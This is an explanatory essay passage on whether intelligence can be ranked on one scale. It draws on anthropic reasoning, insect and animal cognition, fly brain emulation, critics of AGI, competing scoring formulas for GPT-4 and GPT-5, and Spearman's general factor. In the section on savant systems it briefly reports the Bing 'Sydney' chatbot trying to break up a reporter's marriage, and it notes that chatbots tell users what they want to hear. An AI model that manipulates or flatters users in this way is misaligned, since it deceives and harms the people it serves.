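Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here the people in the rooms. You would be certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for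 hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number then favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The choice between these assumptions greatly affects what we can infer from our own existence about how easily intelligence evolves. If we count ourselves as random members of the class of evolved intelligent beings, we can infer nothing, because every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. If we add the self-indication assumption, the odds that intelligence evolves easily rise by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis implies more planets with people like us by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we had given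 that idea any chance at all. Anyone who rejects the assumption for this reason needs other evidence.

Abilities that our ancestors did not need provide evidence of how readily evolution produces them. For example, someone might think it equally likely that echolocation arises on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them. Since people could have evolved without bats or dolphins, finding echolocation here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals outside our own line of descent.

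The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Insects also descend from the wormlike ancestor, so clever bees are another example of intelligence that evolved from it. It seems that learning, memory and tool use can evolve from a worm without an extremely unlikely event.

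Shulman and Bostrom add several reasons why this answers the problem only in part. An octopus brain may work in a way that nobody could extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general one. All these animals also inherited whatever luck their common ancestor had. Eyes, for instance, have developed in many lineages, but always with the help of light-sensitive proteins and control genes that were already present in that ancestor. Early neurons might conceal a similar piece of luck. And the last stretch, from a crow's abilities to ours, has only one known crossing. (Even that is ambiguous, because the first species to make it may prevent others from following. People have caused mass extinctions, and no other hominid survives.)

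So unless we accept the self-indication assumption, intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve. But evidence from octopuses and crows rules out many of the ways it could have been hard, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that we should be somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus expects learning, memory and even abstraction to be common on planets with complex life, because they have evolved so often on Earth. But she suspects that human-like intelligence is as rare as a peacock's tail, because it too may have grown far beyond what survival required by impressing potential mates.

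Her theory of the human brain is speculative, but even if it is right, it weakens the case for AI less than one might expect. On this theory, human intelligence is rare because few animals have needed a brain like ours, rather than because such brains are hard to design. AI companies want to build machines with that intelligence, so a lack of need would not hold AI back.

### What can a bee do with a million neurons?

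The most obvious way to quantify Bostrom's comparison with a beetle or a worm is to count neurons. The table includes the nematode *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm common in laboratories. A beetle of reasonable size probably has a neuron count close to those of the insects in the table.

| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302, in the whole body | 285 million |
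| Fruit fly | about 100,000 | 860,000 |
| Ant | about 250,000 | 340,000 |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | about 90,000 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 |

By this measure, a beetle and a worm are not interchangeable, since the ratio between human and worm is several hundred times the ratio between human and fly. The human-to-fly ratio happens to be close to the millionfold speed advantage that Bostrom thinks a machine could have, but having more neurons is not the same as running faster. If we ran a fly's brain 860,000 times faster, its neurons would fire about as often in total as a person's do, but it would still be a fly's brain. Speed alone would not produce the sort of gap that the beetle is supposed to illustrate, which requires what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

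The number of neurons also doesn't translate simply into abilities. Dornhaus says it has been "surprisingly difficult" to identify cognitive skills that people have and insects lack. Insects and their relatives can recognise individuals, learn from one another, generalise and plan. She contrasts their roughly 100,000 neurons with "around 1 billion" in a human brain. The human figure is actually about 86 billion, which makes the overlap in skills even more surprising.

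In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues taught honeybees the concept of *same*. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and found sugar water only in the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then applied the rule to striped patterns they had not seen in training. Bees that had learned the rule with smells could also apply it to colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm whose marking was *different* from the one at the entrance.

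Bumblebees can also learn to move objects for a reward, which resembles simple tool use. In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained some bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target. The trained bees always moved the farthest of three balls because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. Bees that had watched them mostly moved the nearest ball when they could move any of the three, even if it was a different colour. The observers had evidently learned something about the goal, since copying the movements would have led them to the farthest ball.

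The most demanding of these experiments tested social learning. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened in two steps. A bee had to push one tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push another and reach the sugar. No bee worked this out alone, and the experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step as well. Yet about a third of the untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step. Many scientists had thought that only people could learn from others what they could not have discovered for themselves.

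In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that large brains mostly contain more copies of circuits that small brains already have. The extra copies allow finer perception, more storage and more parallel processing, but do not by themselves lead to new kinds of thought. Models of neural networks suggest that some seemingly advanced skills, such as judging small numbers of objects, require very few neurons.

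A list of skills can make insects and people look more alike than they are, because it records whether an animal can do something, not how well. Such a list credits both a mathematician and a honeybee that can match two colours with abstract thought. Dornhaus acknowledges that "Quantity matters, too". Human brains consist of the same types of cell as other animals' brains, but she accepts that more cells or more connections may eventually produce results that differ in kind. No other animal can match human language, or the amount that people teach one another. Two steps were near the limit of what bumblebees could be taught.

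The research on bees therefore counts against one version of the ladder of nature, in which each higher animal gains a faculty that the lower ones lack, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's comparison. People outperform insects, often by a huge margin, at most of the tasks on which anyone would compare them, though not at every task. Bees can steer by patterns of polarised light in the sky that people can barely see. Dornhaus describes solitary bees in the American Southwest that find and handle the flowers of a single kind of cactus with very few mistakes and without having to learn how. A bumblebee can learn to feed from almost any flower, but it may first take quite a while to learn what a flower is. Such exceptions would not stop anyone from calling people more intelligent than bees. Machines that surpassed people as broadly as people surpass bees would meet Bostrom's definition of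 superintelligence.

The comparison with a beetle cannot show how large the machine's lead would be, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it can. In the same chapter, as MIRI's Rob Bensinger notes, he imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and says we would still have "no idea" what it could do. The distance between a beetle and a human is no better defined than that score.

The comparison with insects is also misleading in one respect, because nobody can explain anything to a beetle, whereas an AI that has learned human language can describe its plans and answer questions about them. Some of its reasoning might be beyond us, but people, unlike beetles, can often check a solution that they could never have found.

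### Simulating the brain of a fly

If whole brain emulation ever works on people, it should work first on something like a fly. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium, an international group, published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule of adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total passes a threshold. To model how the neurons affect one another, they used only the map and a prediction of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.

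When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The researchers also used the simulation to predict which other neurons would take part, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions. The simulation also performed well on a second circuit, which a fly uses to clean its antennae. In 2025, a team at Sandia National Laboratories reported running the same network on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, whose design imitates neurons.

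These achievements fall far short of simulating a whole fly. The simulation leaves out most of the chemistry that changes a fly's behaviour when it is hungry, frightened or courting, and it treats neurons of very different shapes as alike. It also does not learn, so it could not do what the bumblebees did with the two-step box, or even learn to avoid a smell, as a real fly can.

The obstacle is a lack of knowledge about the brain rather than a lack of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives a figure of 1,000 operations a second for each simple neuron. At that rate, the whole network needs about 1.4 × 10⁸ operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could perform 10,000 times that many. Researchers didn't have the map until 27 years later, and they still don't know enough about how individual neurons behave to fill in what it leaves out.

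### The elephant and the mouse

Davis questions Bostrom's quick inference from greater intelligence to greater power. Bostrom observes that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave our species its spectacular control over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase, over the whole earlier history of animals, had no such effect. A further increase might therefore give machines no special power over us, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no special power over it.

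One response is that elephants have large brains but fewer neurons in the cortex than people. In *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), Scott Alexander explains that an elephant's neurons are large and thinly spread, at about 7,000 per milligram of brain. People have about 25,000 per milligram and some birds up to 200,000, which may be why a crow can rival a monkey in intelligence. An elephant still has more neurons in total than a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Alexander puts the number in the cortex at about 5 billion for elephants and 15 billion for people.

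He reports some evidence that these counts track intelligence. When AI Impacts asked people to rate the cleverness of behaviours without telling them which animals were responsible, they judged birds to be about as smart as primates with similar numbers of neurons. But he also mentions an exception: pilot whales seem to have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as people. Slower nerve fibres may explain why they are not cleverer than us, in which case the number of neurons alone does not determine intelligence, even among mammals.

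Counting cortical neurons helps to explain why elephants are not smarter than people, but it does not answer Davis, who was comparing elephants with mice. A mouse has about 14 million neurons in its cortex, and an elephant has about 350 times as many. The elephant is also much more intelligent by any ordinary standard. According to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, elephants use tools, have a sense of number, can recognise themselves in a mirror, and rank with the great apes. Yet their much greater intelligence gives elephants almost no power over mice, which get on perfectly well.

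Bensinger answers that the advantages machines could have are very large, and that evolution could hardly have produced them. No animal can think a million times faster than its relatives, so we have no evidence from nature of what would happen if one did. He also argues that if the random mixing of genes in a single generation can produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering ought to be able to go much further. Davis had anticipated part of this argument. He wrote that we understand the mental processes all people share better than whatever made Einstein exceptional, because there are so few Einsteins to study. Engineers can't learn how to build such a mind just from knowing that nature can produce one.

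I would put more weight on a difference that neither of them dwells on.

 

Elephants cannot pass on much of what they learn, so each generation starts from nearly the same place. People can, and Dornhaus thinks no other animal passes on anything as rich. Human power grew over thousands of years because people added to what earlier people had found out, while their brains hardly changed. An AI that can read, write and copy what it has learned into other machines can also pass on knowledge, and it could build up that knowledge faster than we do. In that respect, its advantage over us would be more like ours over other animals than like an elephant's over a mouse.

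Intelligence is also not the only source of power over the world. Dornhaus points out that photosynthetic bacteria, which have no neurons, gave the Earth its oxygen. Insects have survived every human attempt to get rid of them, even though the gap between a person and a beetle is supposed to represent overwhelming superiority. How much power a machine would gain over people depends on whether it is better at particular things, such as research, engineering, persuasion and planning, and on what opportunities it has to use those skills. An AI could be far ahead of us in those fields even if no one could say whether its lead was comparable to our lead over mice or over beetles.

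## Why do critics say that minds cannot be put in one order?

People outperform insects at so many things that the exceptions hardly matter. The exceptions are larger and more numerous when people are compared with machines, and critics of the single scale think this undermines any claim that one is ahead of the other. Some conclude only that not every pair of minds can be ranked. Others say that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, which is much harder to defend.

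### The squirrel and the centre fielder

Kelly drew the stronger conclusion in his essay, which the magazine Backchannel also ran in April 2017. If intelligence were a single dimension, he writes, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. He knows of no evidence for such an order. Zoologists measure different kinds of thinking separately, and a squirrel that remembers acorns better than we do is less intelligent in other ways. He expects the same of AI. He would call a machine that solves a problem we couldn't solve different, even though we will want to call it smarter. He compares it to an aeroplane, which uses fixed wings and propellers to fly in a way that no animal does.

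Kelly cites no study for the squirrel's memory, but a bat's sonar would support his point equally well. Either example shows that people do not outperform other animals in every mental ability. To conclude that calling one mind smarter than another is "meaningless", he also has to assume that such a comparison requires intelligence to have a single dimension.

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten disputed the assumption that abilities with many dimensions cannot be ranked. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten, because they all beat him by a wide margin at every one of these skills. Felten has no settled view on whether machine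 intelligence will stay multi-dimensional. If it does, he expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension after another, and he thinks it almost certain that they will surpass us eventually.

A reader of the blog objected that we know a centre fielder's component skills and can measure them, and doubted that we understand intelligence as well. We don't, but the lack of an agreed list of mental skills only makes it hard to check whether one mind dominates another. Kelly treats the idea of dominance as meaningful, since he predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could be true or false, so it must make sense to say that one entity does everything we do better.

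His evidence for the prediction is that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut better than we do, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. This evidence is weak because nobody was trying to build a crane that could also run, whereas AI companies are trying to build systems that do as many things as possible.

### Does anyone have a general mind?

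Kelly's second objection is that people do not have general-purpose minds and AIs will not either. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He also cites the engineering maxim that you cannot optimise every dimension at once. A mind like a Swiss army knife would do many things passably, but specialised minds would do each one better.

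Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the first half of this argument on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called the generality of human minds an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

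The two men mostly disagree about what the word "general" means. Nobody has unlimited time and memory, so what a brain could learn in theory is a poor guide to what anyone will learn in practice. People can also be far more general than Deep Blue without being good at everything. If generality is a matter of degree, the term can still make sense even if LeCun is right about our limits.

The engineer's maxim matters more to the forecast, but it concerns what a designer can do with fixed resources. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and skill at each depends only on how much computing a mind devotes to it. A person with 100 units uses one on each task. A machine with 10,000 units can use 100 on each and beat the person at all of them, although a rival that devoted all 10,000 to one task would beat it at that task. To surpass people, a general machine doesn't have to beat the best specialised machine,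 and it can often use that machine as a tool. The maxim would be a bigger obstacle if some human strengths depended on human limits, as Neil Lawrence suspects our social skills do, because extra resources would not help a machine match them.

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), which argues that researchers should give up generality as a goal and specialise. Their goal is a system that could learn to outdo people "at anything important that we can do" and also take on tasks that are beyond us. This is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. The main difference is that their system has to be able to learn each skill, while his already performs better than people. So someone can reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect machines to surpass us at whatever matters.

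### People as the yardstick

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make three complaints about using human-level intelligence as a standard: it shifts, it is vague, and it is arguably unprincipled.

The standard for intelligence shifts because people drop a test once machines pass it. Mastery of chess used to seem a pinnacle of human intellect, until computers achieved it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Some of this shifting is learning from experience, though. Deep Blue played chess well but could do little else, which showed that skill at chess is poor evidence of wider ability. The shifting does harm when people use it to avoid admitting that a forecast has come true, and forecasters can guard against that by naming the tasks in advance.

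Critics object in principle that a human standard rewards whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so the standard could just as well be based on them. Humans learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, hold very little in working memory and soon forget what they have learned. We also depend on a narrow range of surroundings, and almost all our plans would immediately fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling a language model unintelligent because it cannot function in a desert without a power supply may be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for our poor echolocation.

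This is a good reason not to treat the human profile as a natural unit for measuring all possible minds. It matters less for Bostrom's forecast. Someone who asks whether machines will surpass people usually wants to know about the things that people do and care about, so the human profile is the right standard for that question, even if it is arbitrary. Bostrom's definition includes this restriction in the phrase "domains of interest".

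Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, objects to the human standard for another reason. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he criticises the usual division of AI's history into three eras: narrow AI, which is inferior to people; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches them; and superintelligence, which exceeds them. He believes AI became general when researchers began to train language models on unlabelled text and use them interactively. Such a model can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its instructions, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks. He compares this change to the arrival of general-purpose computers with ENIAC in 1945, after which computers became enormously faster but did not change in kind again. It seems to him almost absurd to pick a point in this progression at which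 AI "counts" as AGI.

He even doubts that the line between narrow and general AI is sharp. He thinks a powerful enough model trained only to recognize handwriting would, given enough handwritten treatises, learn to hold a philosophical conversation in handwriting. By that reasoning, AGI might date from the first sequence-predicting machines of the 1940s.

Agüera y Arcas calls a system general if it can attempt any task someone can describe, even if it does the task badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel require it to succeed across a broad range of goals, which is closer to what forecasters care about. A system that tried every task and failed at most of them would meet only Agüera y Arcas's definition. His objection is also compatible with the forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence. He describes AI's performance on each task as below, near or above the human level, and expects AI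 to rise above that level on more and more tasks. Felten describes the same gradual overtaking but divides it into named stages.

### Different formulas, different scores

The complaint about vagueness leads to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument, which is that calculating a single score for general intelligence involves choices at every step, and different choices produce rival formulas. You would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that gives a low total to anyone who fails badly at something important. One choice is whether to count visual perception at all. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it seems to have little in common with verbal puzzles. If visual perception does count, you would also have to decide whether it is one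 type of task or twenty, because dividing an ability more finely gives it more weight even when every item on the list counts equally.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares several such formulas on real systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored two OpenAI systems, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, with 100 as the target for each. They took the ordinary average. Fourati objected that an average lets excellence in one area make up for complete failure in another, and used a *generalised mean* instead:

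*M* = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the scores, and *n* is the number of scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's own measure averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1.

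| How the ten scores are combined | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

The same abilities therefore put GPT-5 either more than halfway to the target or less than a quarter of the way there. The score of 16 also depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth of full marks. Replacing them with a hundredth instead would raise the 16 to about 40.

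Fourati argues that the stricter measure is more realistic because its score for GPT-5, 24, is closer than the ordinary average of 58 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on that test. But the percentage on a test depends on how hard its designers made it, and an easier test would have favoured the ordinary average.

None of these formulas puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, and no sensible formula could, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in all ten areas. The strictest formula gives them equal scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument can cast doubt on two minds' scores, but it casts doubt on their order only when each mind is better than the other at something, like A and B in the worked example. People and present-day AI are each better at some things, so the argument applies to their order. It leaves open whether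 a comparison that depends on weights is meaningless.

### Vague or meaningless?

Many everyday words, such as "healthy", also combine several dimensions. One person can have a better heart than another but worse joints, and we still call some people healthier than others. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden use results from voting theory to examine how such words work. Each dimension of health is like a voter who ranks the candidates, and overall health is like the election result.

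The obvious way to avoid choosing weights is to let the majority of dimensions decide. Here is how that can fail with three minds and three tasks:

| Task | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Suppose three minds, P, Q and R, attempt the same three tasks. P beats Q on two of them, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. We can't rank the three by who wins the most tasks in each pair, because P would be above Q, Q above R, and R above P.

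The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three candidates, each dimension gives only their order, and leads on different dimensions cannot be compared. We might want a rule that turns any set of orders on the separate dimensions into a complete and consistent ranking. If x beats y on every dimension, the rule should put x ahead. The ranking of x and y should depend only on the order of those two on each dimension, and no single dimension should always determine the ranking. Arrow showed that no rule meets all these conditions.

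If the conditions applied to "intelligent", Kelly would be close to right, and we could compare minds only in one respect at a time. D’Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most such words, since we use them to make overall comparisons without trouble. They favour allowing more information than rankings alone. If we can say, even roughly, that a big lead in one ability outweighs a small deficit in another, we can compare minds by a weighted sum of their abilities. But there are endlessly many ways to choose the weights, and nothing singles out one of them as correct.

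They conclude that these comparisons are often vague, which is a less serious problem than being meaningless. The claim that one person is healthier than another is definitely true if it holds on every acceptable way of combining the dimensions, definitely false if it holds on none, and otherwise borderline. They imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and a series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has slightly worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but the answer doesn't change at any particular Suzy. Similarly, a machine that gained abilities one at a time could overtake people without doing so on any particular date.

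According to the same paper, people with very high verbal intelligence rarely have extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for ranking people may not need to cover that combination. A rule for ranking AI does need to cover such cases, because AI systems can combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people rarely do. When abilities go together, most weightings give similar results, and people can argue about who is cleverer without noticing that they have chosen different weights. But the rank of a system that writes well and cannot count may depend entirely on the weights chosen.

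### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider believes that such minds already exist. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls today's chatbots *savant systems* because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. They can draw on much of the internet and write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, and sometimes behave erratically. In February 2023, for example, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Schneider uses the term *hyperintelligent* AI for both savant systems and superintelligences.

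Schneider argues that AI need not become like us before it surpasses us. She uses *strict AGI* for a system whose performance on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. AI may never go through that stage, because engineers would have to "dumb down" its already superhuman abilities, and they have no reason to. A savant system could lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without ever having resembled a person. Anyone waiting for human-like AI as a warning might therefore get no warning. Schneider leaves open whether the last deficits will disappear, and suggests that machines may stay weak at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

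This point holds even if intelligence has a single scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit, but need not take the same path as everyone else. They go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They are also uneasy about the word "savant", given its history as a stereotype of autistic people, and introduce their own term. An intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. A dog is more familiar to us than an octopus, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. Calling one mind stranger than another doesn't mean it is better or worse.

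Critics of a single ranking argue that one bizarre mistake on a test does not prove a machine inferior. That would follow only if minds stood in a single line and every mind could do whatever the minds below it could. For example, engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference, yet an image-recognition program will put it in the wrong category. Some people have taken these *adversarial examples* as proof that the programs never understood the categories. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that are really present in the images and that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

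Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them generally as capable as people. At best, the puzzles in these tests predict wider abilities in humans. Researchers have to test machines to find out whether the puzzles predict anything similar in them.

All this seems right about a single result, but a system that fails at many unrelated tasks, or at one on which many others depend, really is less capable. A rare, baffling mistake can also be enough to rule out a system for some purposes. Someone choosing software to drive a bus may reject a program that drives better than humans on most roads but occasionally mistakes a lorry for the sky.

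Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that we will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as it is built differently from us. This does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions, since a machine could lead in all of them. A different design does not guarantee it either. A pocket calculator is built nothing like a brain, yet we do no part of arithmetic better than it does. The prediction may be right, but only experience with actual systems can settle it.

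### Larger than human

In *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (AGI Friday, July 2025), Daniel Reeves answers the critics with a parody borrowed from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people. According to the spoof, "human-level largeness" is unclear because it could mean the same height, weight or volume. People vary in all three, and there are infinitely many other measures, so any future machine will surely be larger on some and smaller on others.

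The joke works because a container ship is clearly larger than a person, even though size has several dimensions and no agreed way of combining them. Other cases are harder. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually lighter, and there is no good answer to which is larger. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think words like "larger" behave this way, applying clearly in some cases but not in others. An argument that "larger" never applies must contain a mistake.

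The comparison is less helpful as a guide to AI. Size has only a few measures, such as height, weight and volume, which have agreed units and tend to increase together. Mental abilities are far more numerous and mostly lack units, and a machine can be strong in one and weak in another. The spoof therefore rebuts the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine will ever far surpass us in every mental ability, as a container ship exceeds a human body on every measure of size.

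Reeves defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than people. A commenter on his article, who had been debating the question with him, disputes that this point will ever come. The commenter expects AIs to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, however skilled they become. AIs may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something really big will run into those weak spots anyway. The commenter still thinks AI could threaten human existence.

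Reeves's own example suggests that his standard is too strict. He admits that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. If surpassing chimps meant being smarter in every way, we would not have surpassed them, even though, as he puts it, they survive because we let them. A growing child also becomes smarter than a chimp, although there is no exact day when this happens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill us all, also accept that there can be some exceptions to a single order. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, in the book's online supplement, they agree with critics such as Ernest Davis that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity, but they still see a clear gap between people and chimpanzees. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also in the supplement,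 describes two siblings, one who composes better music and one who writes better novels. It may be hard to say which is smarter. But if one sibling is better at two thousand things and the other at one, Yudkowsky and Soares think it silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

A critic can correctly answer that counting skills is as arbitrary as weighting them, since novel-writing alone could be divided into two thousand skills. But if all the margins are equal, the person with the single advantage comes out ahead only when that skill counts for more than the other two thousand combined. That weighting would be right for a job that used only that skill, but it would not be plausible as a measure of intelligence in general.

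The strength of the critics' argument depends on which weightings are allowed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on rival formulas that are about equally plausible. If they treated every conceivable weighting as equally good, no one could claim that people are smarter than squirrels, because some weighting would favor squirrels. They also accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". By their own definition, people are therefore more generally intelligent than Deep Blue, even though it would beat nearly all of us at chess. If a future machine were ahead of us on almost any plausible measure, they could hardly object to the claim that it had surpassed us.

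## Do humans and other animals have one general mental ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on the others too, so the choice of weights matters less than it would if abilities were unrelated. This correlation is the main evidence that human intelligence has something like a single scale. Psychologists have confirmed it for more than a century but don't agree on its cause. The evidence for a similar correlation in other animals is much weaker.

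### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, after testing 123 people. Most were pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He measured how well they could distinguish musical notes, weights and shades, and compared the results with their school marks and with other people's opinions of them. In the village, he asked the oldest child which of the others showed the most "sharpness and common sense out of school".

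He expressed each comparison as a *correlation*, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. At the preparatory school, marks in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.71 on average. More surprisingly, among the boys who took music lessons, these marks correlated at 0.57 with the ability to tell notes apart.

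Spearman suspected that the true links were closer still, because errors of measurement hide part of any correlation. He devised a correction that psychologists still use:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ show how well repeated measurements of each ability agree. In the village school, the ratings of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38. But the ratings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the three sensory tests at 0.25. Spearman's corrected estimates ranged from 0.96 to 1.04 and averaged 1.00. He concluded that examinations, common sense, musical talent and keen hearing all draw on "one great common Intellective Function".

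To test the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, which was right because they had aimed at the same bands. His conclusion about the mind is less secure. No correlation can exceed 1, so his estimate of 1.04 from two dozen children must have a wide margin of error. Even a perfect correlation would apply only to what the three senses share, which is not much if they correlate at 0.25. Later theories have given separate abilities a much larger role.

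### Extracting a general factor

The general factor, or *g*, is a single variable that accounts for much of the correlation among different tests. A simple way to approximate *g* is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this sum the *first principal component*. They require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise they could increase the variation without limit by using larger weights.

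Suppose that many people take three tests, and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Variance measures how widely scores spread out, and we can rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes 3 in all. Since the three tests have identical relations to one another, the first component weights them equally, at 1/√3 each. Its variance is therefore a third of the variance of the simple total:

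variance of the total = 3 + (6 × 0.5) = 6

variance of the first component = 6 / 3 = 2

(The 6 inside the brackets appears because each of the three pairs counts twice.) The first component carries 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds. The same reasoning gives a general formula for *n* tests that all correlate at *r*:

share of the first component = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A high share from a short battery of tests is less impressive than it looks, because the share depends partly on the number of tests. Three completely unrelated tests would still give a share of one third. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the share is two thirds with three tests but only 55 per cent with ten.

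The percentage also depends on the method. *Factor analysis* models only the variance that tests share and treats the rest as specific to each test. In this example, a single factor that correlates with each test at about 0.71 explains all the correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That factor accounts for half the variance in the scores, so one researcher could report 67 per cent and another 50 per cent from the same data.

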